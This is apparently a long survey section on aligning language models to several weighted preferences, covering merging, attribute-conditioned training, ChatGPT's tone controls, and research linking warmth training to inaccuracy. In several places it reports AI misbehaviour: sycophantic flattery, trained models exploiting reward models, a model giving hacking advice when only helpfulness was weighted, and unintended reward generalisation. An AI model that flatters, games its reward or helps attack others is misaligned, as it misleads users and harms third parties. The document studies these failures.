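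In their captioning test, Rame and colleagues found that mixing the models in proportion to the user's weights was close to the best choice. On a summarising task, however, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, found that this could lose up to 24.7% of the achievable total. The best mix also depends on the prompt, because a user who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally may need different mixes for a risky question and a harmless one. The system in *Evolutionary Soups* adjusts the mix for each prompt and at each layer of the network. It beat the other adjustable methods, but on a task that combined harmlessness, helpfulness and humour it still fell short of training a model for each preference.

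*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes sharp drops in performance after merging to specialist models that diverged during separate training. It proposes training each specialist on a mixture of data that favours its own goal but includes the others. This worked better in tests on two base models, though only with training on example answers, not with reinforcement learning.

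### Predicting which attributes conflict

If two attributes usually improve together, one model may serve everyone. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (September 2026), Tsoi and Dönmez of the University of Stuttgart tested whether developers can tell this in advance. They paired helpfulness with seven other attributes, four from HelpSteer's human ratings and three from UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. Verbosity counted twice, once for longer answers and once for shorter ones, which made eight settings. For each setting, they trained MODPO models with several weightings of the two attributes.

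Before this training, they measured the conflict rate and the correlation between the two attributes. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs, excluding ties, in which the more helpful answer is worse on the other attribute. For the correlation, they had the reference model answer 400 prompts, scored the answers on both attributes with ArmoRM, and correlated the two sets of scores. A high correlation and a low conflict rate should mean that one model can improve both attributes. They also scored the finished models with ArmoRM, and the last column of the table compares them with the reference model.

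| Paired with helpfulness | Ratings from | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Humans | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | Humans | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | Humans | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity | Humans | −0.16 | 23% | Only w = 0.9 |
| Brevity | Humans | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None |
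| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measurements mostly worked for the human ratings. With w at 0.1, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Both gains were smaller at w = 0.8, which gives helpfulness far more weight, so changing w did not trade one attribute for the other. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that offering users a setting for such a pair would be a false choice. However, the two gains are close to a single result counted twice, because the attributes overlap heavily in HelpSteer's human ratings and even more in ArmoRM's scores.

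Brevity did trade off against helpfulness. At w = 0.1, answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.573 for helpfulness, while at w = 0.8 they averaged 217 words and scored 0.696. Even for brevity, some middle settings shortened answers with little loss of helpfulness. At w = 0.4, answers averaged 84 words and scored 0.628, compared with 202 words and 0.621 for the reference model. A conflict rate of 77% therefore doesn't mean that every cut in length makes answers less helpful.

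#### Where the measurements failed

The UltraFeedback pairs looked compatible in advance, yet every trained model scored worse than the reference model on the second attribute. Many of these models had started to produce rambling answers. In the worst case, answers averaged about 970 words, and 97% of them repeated some four-word sequence.

Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again from the same models, with settings that discourage repetition. Average length fell by more than half for UltraFeedback and by almost half for HelpSteer. HelpSteer scores barely changed, but UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Scores for honesty and instruction-following, along with helpfulness, were now higher than the reference model's at every weight, while truthfulness scores stayed lower. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text.

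It isn't clear how much the answers improved, because the same reward model graded both versions and may just give repetitive answers lower scores. The experiment also doesn't show that AI ratings caused the problem. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings follow length more closely than human ratings do, but the UltraFeedback models also started from a different base model and were trained for fewer steps.

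### Reaching weights nobody trained

The same study tested whether a few trained models can replace the rest. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness at six weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The MODPO formula doesn't work at w = 0, so there they used a model trained only on harmlessness. They also trained models at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tried to match these with the first six, either by using the model with the nearest weight or by merging the two neighbours in equal parts. They also tried using the nearest of only three models, at 0, 0.5 and 1.

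| Method | Average gap in helpfulness | Average gap in harmlessness | Comparisons with no detected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 2 of 10 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 1 of 8 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 5 of 10 |

The six models' average scores span about 11 points on helpfulness and 16 on harmlessness, so merging missed the directly trained models' scores by roughly a tenth of the range. Merging had the smallest gap overall, but neither method reliably matched direct training. For example, at a target of 0.9, the merged model scored 6.81 for helpfulness and the directly trained model scored 4.75.

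The target of 4.75 is odd because the model trained with less weight on helpfulness, 0.8, was more helpful, scoring 5.80. Merging could not have reached 4.75, since a merged model's scores always fell between its neighbours' scores. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so part of the gap may be chance variation between training runs. If so, training directly at a chosen weight is also an imprecise way to get the intended trade-off.

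Once a family of models is finished, people can choose among them by comparing answers instead of stating weights. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Some of those alternatives may be dangerous, though. When Kong and colleagues asked their system how to hack a computer network, it refused when half or all of the weight was on harmlessness, but gave practical advice when all of it was on helpfulness.

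### Outcomes that no weights select

A balanced point on the trade-off curve can be impossible to reach with weighted sums, however good the training, like the third answer in the fasting example. Suppose a model can produce three outcomes on the curve, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two attributes. With weight w on the first attribute and 1 − w on the second, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the balanced outcome. On a graph, that outcome lies below the straight line between the other two.

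One reply is that nobody needs the balanced outcome, because a model that picks one of the extremes at random, with equal chances, averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both attributes. More generally, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that random mixtures of the outcomes that weighted sums find are enough to build the whole curve. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums reach every point on the curve if a system may act at random, but can miss some if it may not.

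But each user gets an answer that scores 1 on one attribute and 0 on the other, never the average. Hayes and colleagues give the example of patients, who would probably object to a random choice of medicines. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), the right criterion depends on whether a person cares about the average over many uses or the result of a single one. To someone who judges an answer by its weaker attribute, every answer from the random mixture is worth 0, while the balanced answer is worth 0.45. Someone asking how to fast safely is in this position, because an overcautious answer tomorrow doesn't make up for a dangerous one today.

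MODPO's pull towards the reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With w = 0.5, β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three answers equally often, the ideal trained model writes each extreme answer 38% of the time and the balanced one 23%. No value of w makes the balanced answer the most likely.

Other scoring rules can select the balanced outcome. The Chebyshev rule measures how far an outcome falls short of the best possible score on each attribute, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and picks the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for either extreme and 0.275 for the balanced outcome, so the rule picks the balanced one. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that, in small simulated environments, this rule found more of the curve's dents than weighted sums did, though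 not all. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) instead changes the weights while a language model trains, and reports better results on all attributes than with fixed weights.

Neither remedy protects individual users if developers apply it only to a model's average scores. When applied to averages, even the Chebyshev rule selects the random mixture, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.25. To make the rule select the balanced answer, developers have to apply it to each answer before averaging.

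## SteerLM and later models that read attribute weights

Developers can avoid training or merging a model for every trade-off by using a single model that takes the trade-off as part of its input. Users can then change it by editing a few numbers in the prompt. In the first models of this kind, the numbers were the scores the answer should get. In most newer ones, they are weights instead, and this difference affects which answer a person receives.

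### SteerLM: asking for a score

In attribute-conditioned generation, developers take answers that already have attribute scores, add each answer's scores to its prompt, and train the model to write that answer. If curt replies are labeled "verbosity 1" and rambling ones "verbosity 8", the model learns which kind of text goes with each label, and users can later enter the labels they want. Bad answers are also useful for training, because the model learns what "quality 2" looks like and users can still request a higher score.

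Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, built such a model at NVIDIA as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. They started from Open Assistant, a public set of 48,800 conversations with human ratings, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a model to predict an answer's scores, from 0 to 9, on seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness.
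2. They used this predictor to score their training data, including 348,600 conversations from a dataset without such ratings.
3. They trained a language model to write each answer from its prompt and its scores.
4. They had the language model write new answers with quality set to 9, scored these with the predictor, and trained on them again.

The labels in the last step were the scores the new answers actually got, so an answer that missed its target was still a correctly labelled example.

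Predicted scores even out differences between raters, which Dong and colleagues count as an advantage because some raters are stricter than others. But they also even out real disagreement about what is funny or toxic, so everyone who asks for "humour 9" gets responses based on the same idea of humour.

On 80 test prompts, GPT-4 gave the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model a total of 655.75 points and ChatGPT 3.5 a total of 629.25. The team set quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0 throughout, so the scores don't measure how well the model followed other settings. NVIDIA also released a 70-billion-parameter version that let users set creativity, complexity and verbosity.

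In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the original SteerLM doesn't ensure that answers match the requested scores. Their revision, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers to each request and trains the model towards those that fit the request better. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) still used SteerLM-style labels as a baseline for a newer method.

### Levels and weights

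"Verbosity 2 out of 4" is a level, meaning the right amount of an attribute, so overshooting it is as bad as falling short. "Brevity counts twice as much as detail" gives weights, which determine how much of one attribute is worth giving up for more of another. With weights, more of an attribute is always better if no other attribute gets worse.

Requesting attribute levels and setting weights can lead to different answers. In the fasting example, answer 3 scored 0.6 on detail and 0.5 on caution, and no weights could select it over its two lopsided rivals. Someone who requests those levels gets it. But if a fourth answer scored 0.9 on detail and 0.8 on caution, any positive weights would rank it above answer 3, while a system that aims for the requested levels would still return answer 3. That may be right for caution, since some readers find heavy warnings preachy, but it would make no sense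 for correctness. Levels therefore suit attributes that people want a certain amount of, such as length and humour, and weights suit attributes that people always want more of, such as correctness.

A requested combination of levels can also be impossible to satisfy. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. Probably no such summary exists, and the labels don't indicate which attribute matters more, so the model's behaviour becomes unpredictable. Weights avoid this problem because some possible answer always has the highest weighted total.

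Their own method, directional preference alignment, uses weights whose squares add up to 1, such as 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity. The negative weight means the user wants less of the attribute, which ArmoRM's weights cannot express. Suppose a long summary scores 70 on helpfulness and 60 on verbosity, and a short one scores 60 and 40. With these weights, the totals are 20 and 24, so the short summary wins. If the weight on verbosity were +0.6, the long one would win, 92 to 72.

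In training, the system draws a prompt and a set of weights at random, writes several answers, and keeps the one with the highest weighted total. It then trains on the kept answers and repeats. Wang and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with helpfulness and verbosity as the only attributes. Users could control the trade-off between the two, and the answers remained competitive with those from DPO.

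#### Turning weights into levels

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets users state weights, then uses a formula to convert them into the levels the model reads. As in SteerLM, training pairs each answer with its scores, which here come from reward models. A second round of training adds newly generated answers that score near the trade-off curve, because the original data contains few of them. The whole process took about a tenth of the GPU-hours needed to train separate models by reinforcement learning.

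Yang and colleagues convert weights into target scores by giving any attribute with a weight of at least 1/N, where N is the number of attributes, the highest score found in the training data. For an attribute with a smaller weight w, the target is N · w of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore become targets at 100% and 40% of the range. Another formula in the same paper turns these weights into 97% and 24%. Yang and colleagues report that performance depends little on the choice of formula, but a weight of 0.2 has no fixed meaning for the user because the target depends on that choice. Under the rule they chose, equal weights on two attributes also set both targets to the maximum, whatever the prompt, which brings back the *Romeo and Juliet* problem.

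### One model trained on a grid of weights

The 2026 methods train models to act on the weights directly. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) puts the weights at the start of the prompt and uses reinforcement learning to raise the weighted total of the scores. One training run covers eleven settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One graphics card was enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

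Their method also includes a penalty that applies when the model's average scores differ from the user's weights by more than a set tolerance. For a user who puts 0.8 on humour and 0.2 on helpfulness, the penalty grows as the average humour score moves further from 0.8 or the average helpfulness score moves further from 0.2. At each step, an automatic rule balances the penalty against the weighted total to try to find a change that improves both. The 0.2 therefore sets a target level for helpfulness as well as its importance. A user who cares mostly about jokes would presumably still welcome extra helpfulness that didn't reduce humour, but the penalty can discourage it.

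He and colleagues trained Llama models on two pairs of attributes and compared them with Rewards-in-Context, merged models and separately trained models. They measured hypervolume, which for two attributes is the area between the trade-off curve and a poor reference point, so a larger value means better or more varied results. They also measured rank correlation (Kendall's tau), which is 1 when the results fall in the order that the weights specify.

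| Method | Hypervolume, humour–helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness–helpfulness | Rank correlation, humour–helpfulness | Rank correlation, harmlessness–helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Model for All | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Separate models | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Merged models | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The gain in hypervolume is large for humour and modest for harmlessness. The comparison with separate models is uneven, because they covered only five weightings and fewer points tend to give a smaller hypervolume. The rank correlations barely distinguish the new method from merging or separate training. A perfect correlation doesn't show that a setting has much effect, since a model whose humour rises only slightly at each step also scores 1.

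### Why average training neglects some users

A model that reads weights is trained on a sample of them, usually to achieve a high average total over that sample. Suppose 90% of the training weights are fairly balanced and 10% are extreme. Model A achieves 0.8 for balanced weights and 0.3 for extreme ones, while model B achieves 0.7 and 0.6. Model A has the better average, 0.75 to 0.69, so training favours it even though it serves users with extreme weights poorly. Training can therefore still favour the average user, even when every user can set their own weights.

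Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, argue that no fixed selection of weights solves this, because developers don't know in advance which weights will be hard to serve. When they trained mostly on balanced weights, the model did well on the pair of harmlessness and helpfulness, but its range of outcomes narrowed sharply on humour and helpfulness. Training mostly on extreme weights restored the range for humour and helpfulness. The weights that are hard to serve can also change as the model improves.

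Their October paper therefore adjusts the selection during training. The goal is

max over θ, min over α, of the average of Σₖ wₖ · Jₖ(θ, w), with w drawn from Dir(α)

Here θ stands for the language model's parameters, and Jₖ(θ, w) is its average score on attribute k when set to weights w. Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to 1, and α controls where the draws cluster. In each round, the system first tries a small batch of weights and adjusts α to favour those with low total scores. It then draws new weights from the adjusted distribution and trains the language model on them. Training only on the worst weighting would be less stable, because the worst weighting could change sharply from one round to the next.

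Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with prompts that state the attribute weights in ordinary language, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," and called the method MAESTRO. They compared it with Rewards-in-Context, ordinary merging, Bone Soups, which merges models trained on mixed goals, and Panacea, which builds the attribute weights into the network and trains on a fixed selection of them. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the table gives each method's weighted total at the weights where it scores lowest (higher is better) and how much training it needed.

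| Method | Harmlessness–helpfulness | Humour–helpfulness | Summary quality–faithfulness | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 | at least 18.78 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 | 20.37 |
| Merged models | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 | 18.53 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO was clearly best on the two assistant tasks, and it used less than a tenth of the 101.94 GPU-hours that eleven separate models needed. On summarisation, three rivals did better in their worst-served settings than MAESTRO did in its own. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the two scores being nearly independent on that task, which leaves little trade-off to manage.

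"Worst-served", though, describes a setting of the weights, which may not match any group's preferences. If nobody holds those weights, improving the model's results for them helps nobody. A low total also doesn't prove neglect, because the best achievable total may be lower for some weights than for others. A fairer measure would compare each total with the best that a model trained only for those weights could reach.

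### Combining attributes while writing

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, May 2026) requires no training. The user describes each attribute in words, such as "use concise language", and gives it a weight. As the model writes, MATO adjusts its choice of each token (a word or part of one).

The system judges how well a token fits an attribute by running the same model with and without that attribute's description in the prompt. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the token's two probabilities, much as DPO uses the ratio between a trained model and its reference model. For example, a token that becomes twice as likely when the prompt includes a description of concise language counts as concise.

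MATO adds up these rewards over the answer so far and gives more weight to attributes that have fallen behind. If attribute k started with weight vₖ and has accumulated reward Rₖ, its new weight is

wₖ = vₖ · e^(−Rₖ/τ) / Σⱼ vⱼ · e^(−Rⱼ/τ)

The number τ controls how close the weights stay to the user's original ones. With τ at 1, two attributes that start at 0.5 each and have accumulated rewards of 2 and 1 get new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. For each possible token, the system takes the probability from each separate description and raises it to the power of that description's weight. It multiplies the results by the token's probability from a prompt that contains all the descriptions. It then strengthens the combined preference in up to 80 small steps before choosing the token.

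The main test used 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences drawn from a list of 107. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer met each preference. The table shows how often an answer scored at least 3 on all four preferences. OPAD is an earlier method that also adjusts token choices, but treats all the preferences as a single one.

| Model | No preferences given | Preferences in the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
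|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from stating the preferences in the prompt. MATO improved results further but took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for models trained to follow weights. A 500-token answer would take 80 seconds instead of 25, although running the separate descriptions in parallel reduces the delay somewhat.

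Luo and colleagues also varied the relative weights of humour and helpfulness in steps of 0.2, because a test with equal weights can't show whether a system follows unequal ones. Among the methods that need no training, MATO gave the best control. The trained models' outputs changed most smoothly as the weight shifted from one attribute to the other.

The automatic rebalancing can also reverse the user's priorities. Suppose someone puts 0.8 on expertise and 0.2 on accessibility, and expertise gets ahead by 3 units of reward. With τ at 1, the weights for the next token become 0.17 and 0.83. A higher τ keeps the weights closer to what the user chose but boosts neglected attributes less.

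### Where the weights come from

None of these methods determines what a group wants. He et al. used an evenly spaced grid of weights, and Lee et al. set the weights during training. Luo et al. assume that the user supplies both the attributes and their importance, and say that inferring them is outside the paper's scope.

Asking people for weights is difficult because a weight only has meaning relative to the scale of the scores. If developers replaced the harmlessness reward model with one whose scores were spread twice as widely, a 50-50 setting would behave like 67-33 in favour of harmlessness on the old scale. Rewards-in-Context rescales every attribute to have the same spread in the training data, but a typical difference in humour may still matter less to someone than a typical difference in harmlessness. Estimating weights from people's choices avoids the problem, since the regression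 fits the weights to whatever scale the scores use.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict the weights from the prompt. Part of the training signal comes from reward models that score the language model's own answers. A formula turns these scores into reference weights (scores of 2 and 1 can become 0.73 and 0.27), so an attribute on which the answer already does well gets more weight. These weights reflect the answers the model tends to write and, like ArmoRM's, are the same for every reader.

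#### Matching a value profile

*Steerable Pluralism*, by Adams, Hu and colleagues, starts from a profile of desired levels instead. For each attribute, a language model receives the definition and five similar examples with known scores. It gives its reasons, then scores all the candidate answers together. The system picks the answer whose scores are closest to the profile in straight-line distance. Because the scores don't depend on the profile, the system can reuse them for any number of users.

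Adams and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2's five attributes and on six moral values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They counted a choice as correct if the existing human labels also put that answer closest to the profile. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the system was right 56.0% of the time across all 3,125 possible HelpSteer2 profiles, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a sample of 50 profiles, it was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% when the prompt only described the profile.

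One of these profiles sets helpfulness, correctness and coherence to their lowest possible values, which few readers would want. The labels also hide some disagreement. If one annotation marks an answer as supporting loyalty, another marks it as opposing loyalty and a third marks it as neutral, the answer gets 0.5, the same score as an answer unrelated to loyalty.

The distance formula weights all attributes equally, so it penalizes a response that is slightly too long as much as one that is slightly too inaccurate. Adams and colleagues suggest adding weights in future work. A weighted distance, Σₖ wₖ · (score − target)², would let people state both how much of an attribute they want and how much it matters to them. They also leave user studies to future work.

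### Testing against real people

A model can respond to every change of a setting and still misrepresent the people whose preferences the setting is meant to express. One reason is that it may have learned to score well on a particular reward model. When Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with reward models not used in training, their own method stayed ahead but the scores of Rewards-in-Context collapsed. Luo and colleagues likewise found that trained models could exploit weaknesses in a reward model without writing meaningful answers.

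Even an accurate score may not match what people mean by the attribute. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, MAESTRO gave a list if all the weight was on helpfulness and refused to answer if all of it was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it gave the list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. Many people who put safety first might prefer that answer to a refusal, but finding out would require asking them.

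In their October 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the model with independent evidence from the group, both with and without the setting:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H)

P_H is how often members of the group give each response, P₀ is how often the model gives it by default, and P_g is how often the model gives it when it is set to that group. D measures the distance between two such distributions. A positive Δ means the setting brought the model closer to the group.

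Suppose 60% of group B favours the cautious side of a yes-or-no question, and the model takes that side 40% of the time by default. If the group's setting raises this to 70%, the distance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so Δ is 0.10. If the setting raises it to 95%, the model overshoots, the distance grows to 0.35, and Δ is −0.15. In that case the model would represent the group better with no setting, even though the increase to 95% would score higher on a test of responsiveness than the increase to 70%.

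Wu and Bodhwani add that the result should hold when someone rewords the setting, and that unrelated abilities should not get worse. The setting should also change little on questions where the groups hardly differ, since a model that produces large differences there is relying on a stereotype.

Matching a group's frequencies suits simulated surveys better than personal advice, and Wu and Bodhwani accept that other kinds of settings need other evidence. For attribute weights, researchers could estimate a group's weights from some members' choices, then show other members pairs of new answers without saying which weights produced each answer. Members should choose answers written with their own group's weights more often than answers written with the population's average weights or another group's weights. If they like all three equally well, the weights have captured nothing specific to the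 group, even if the model follows them smoothly.

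## ChatGPT's tone settings

In December 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users four controls, called Characteristics, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users can set each one to more, default or less. The controls bring adjustable attributes to a mass-market product, though OpenAI chose the attributes and limited them to style.

### How the controls work

A year later, OpenAI's help page for the feature, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, still describes the same four controls, each with the same three positions, which makes 81 combinations. Users can also choose a base style, either the default or one of six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. For anything else, they can write custom instructions.

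ChatGPT's four controls include none of the five attributes that NVIDIA's raters scored for HelpSteer. There isn't even a control for length, so someone who wants shorter answers has to pick the Efficient style or write an instruction.

An option such as "more warmth" sets a shift from the default rather than a weight or a level, and OpenAI can change the default. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for Free and Go users in October 2026 but left the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. A Free user who had chosen "more warmth" may therefore have received less warmth than before without changing the setting. A TechRadar reviewer wanted sliders instead of three options (*ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*), but the effect of a slider position would also change with the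 default unless OpenAI tied it to a fixed scale.

### Too flattering, then too cold

The controls followed a year of complaints about tone. OpenAI first withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users objected that the new model sounded less friendly. OpenAI let them choose between models again and promised a warmer GPT-5, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports. Some users were also complaining about GPT-5.2's tone when the controls arrived on 19 December.

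Any single tone was likely to annoy some users, and separate settings are a sensible response to the people who found GPT-5 cold. But they are a poor solution to sycophancy, because someone who enjoys being agreed with may choose the setting that produces more agreement and end up believing something false. So it matters whether a model can become warmer without becoming more agreeable.

### What users cannot adjust

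OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules with different degrees of authority. A rule's authority determines how far a user can change it.

| Behaviour | How users can change it |
|---|---|
| Tone and style | Explicitly, or through hints in the conversation |
| Truthfulness and objectivity | Only through explicit instructions |
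| Hard rules, such as refusing to help make a bomb | Not at all |

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to never letting customization in ChatGPT override anything above the level of style guidelines. Political even-handedness comes under objectivity, which ranks above that level, so no setting makes every answer lean left or right, though users can still ask for an essay that argues one side. OpenAI also promises not to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own background instructions to ChatGPT.

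The case for hard rules is strongest where an answer can hurt someone other than the reader. The weighted sum includes only the reader's group, so it ignores anyone else the answer affects, such as the owner of a hacked network. Kong and colleagues' system gave practical hacking advice once all the weight was on helpfulness, which shows what can happen when a user's weights are the only limit.

OpenAI protects truthfulness for a different reason, arguing that users who want another factual stance should have to ask for it explicitly so that the change is visible to them. If a "friendly" setting also made ChatGPT more willing to endorse a user's views on immigration, someone who had chosen it months earlier for its chattiness would have no reason to suspect that its answers on the subject had changed too.

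Neither argument fully covers caution about risks that people take themselves. In the fasting example, group A wanted detail and group B wanted warnings, and the main person at risk was the one asking. ChatGPT has no control for either attribute. A user can write "keep the warnings short" in the custom instructions, which may work, but OpenAI still decides how much caution everyone else gets. The company acknowledges that being "helpful and safe" involves value judgements on which people will not all agree. It treats this as a reason to publish rules that people can criticise, which is fair, though publishing the rules doesn't settle who should write them. (OpenAI has also consulted the public about them, as a later section describes.)

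An October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec dropped most of the detailed style guidance, so that style should depend more on users' preferences, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. It also organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The division of authority stayed much the same. OpenAI sets the boundaries and users direct the model within them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

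All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match the document, partly because training can teach them things nobody intended.

### Testing whether warmth affects accuracy

OpenAI tells users that the controls keep "the same capabilities" and change only the style. In the example on its help page, though, the two sample answers also differ in content. Both give tips for a job interview. The warmer one recommends preparing a few strong stories, practicing out loud and being curious about the team. The cooler one also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, so a reader who followed the warmer one would arrive knowing less about the employer. These are short illustrations, not evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

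Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested the underlying assumption on trained models. They first reported the results in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and then in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

The team took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. The team then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

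Both versions of each model answered questions from four tests, 500 from each except the conspiracy test, which has only 125. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the team checked its marking against human judgments. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test.

| Test | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 8.4 |
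| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 4.9 |

On plain questions, the average rise was 7.43 points, or about seven more wrong answers in every hundred. The abstract gives a much larger rise of 10 to 30 points.

The gap widened when the researchers added personal remarks to the questions. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but only 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and 12.1 when the user also made an emotional remark.

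#### Ruling out other causes

Any further training can damage a model, so the team also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in ways other than tone, but the result makes it unlikely that further training alone caused the warm models' extra errors.

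The warm models' shorter answers didn't explain the gap either. They averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, but warmth training still added 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A model can keep its test scores and still give worse answers in conversation. OpenAI's phrase "the same capabilities" could therefore be true of ChatGPT's controls even if a warmer answer is less likely to be right.

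### Training a model and changing a setting

Ibrahim and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's tone settings, and the version of GPT-4o they trained dates from August 2024. The settings may also work differently from their training, which changed a model's parameters and so affected every answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* suggests that OpenAI's settings probably extend the custom instructions, which add text to the model's input. An instruction to be warm doesn't change the parameters, and the model processes it along with any instructions to be accurate.

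There is some evidence that a warmth instruction harms accuracy less. Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o also tended to become less accurate when the team put its warmth instructions in the system prompt (the background text a model reads before the conversation), but the effect was smaller and less consistent. In the worst conditions, when users stated false beliefs, errors still rose by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

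The difference between training and settings is less clear in a commercial product, because a company may also train its model to follow the settings. ChatGPT once had a base style called Nerdy, which relied on a system prompt and a reward during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this reward tended to favour answers mentioning goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

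OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. One likely reason is that developers reused the model's answers as examples in later training. OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

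A stray mention of a goblin is harmless, but if a reward for warmth also favoured agreement, the same process could make ChatGPT agree more with people who had left the warmth setting at its default or turned it down. One group's preferred style would then change the answers every other group received, which separate weights are supposed to prevent.

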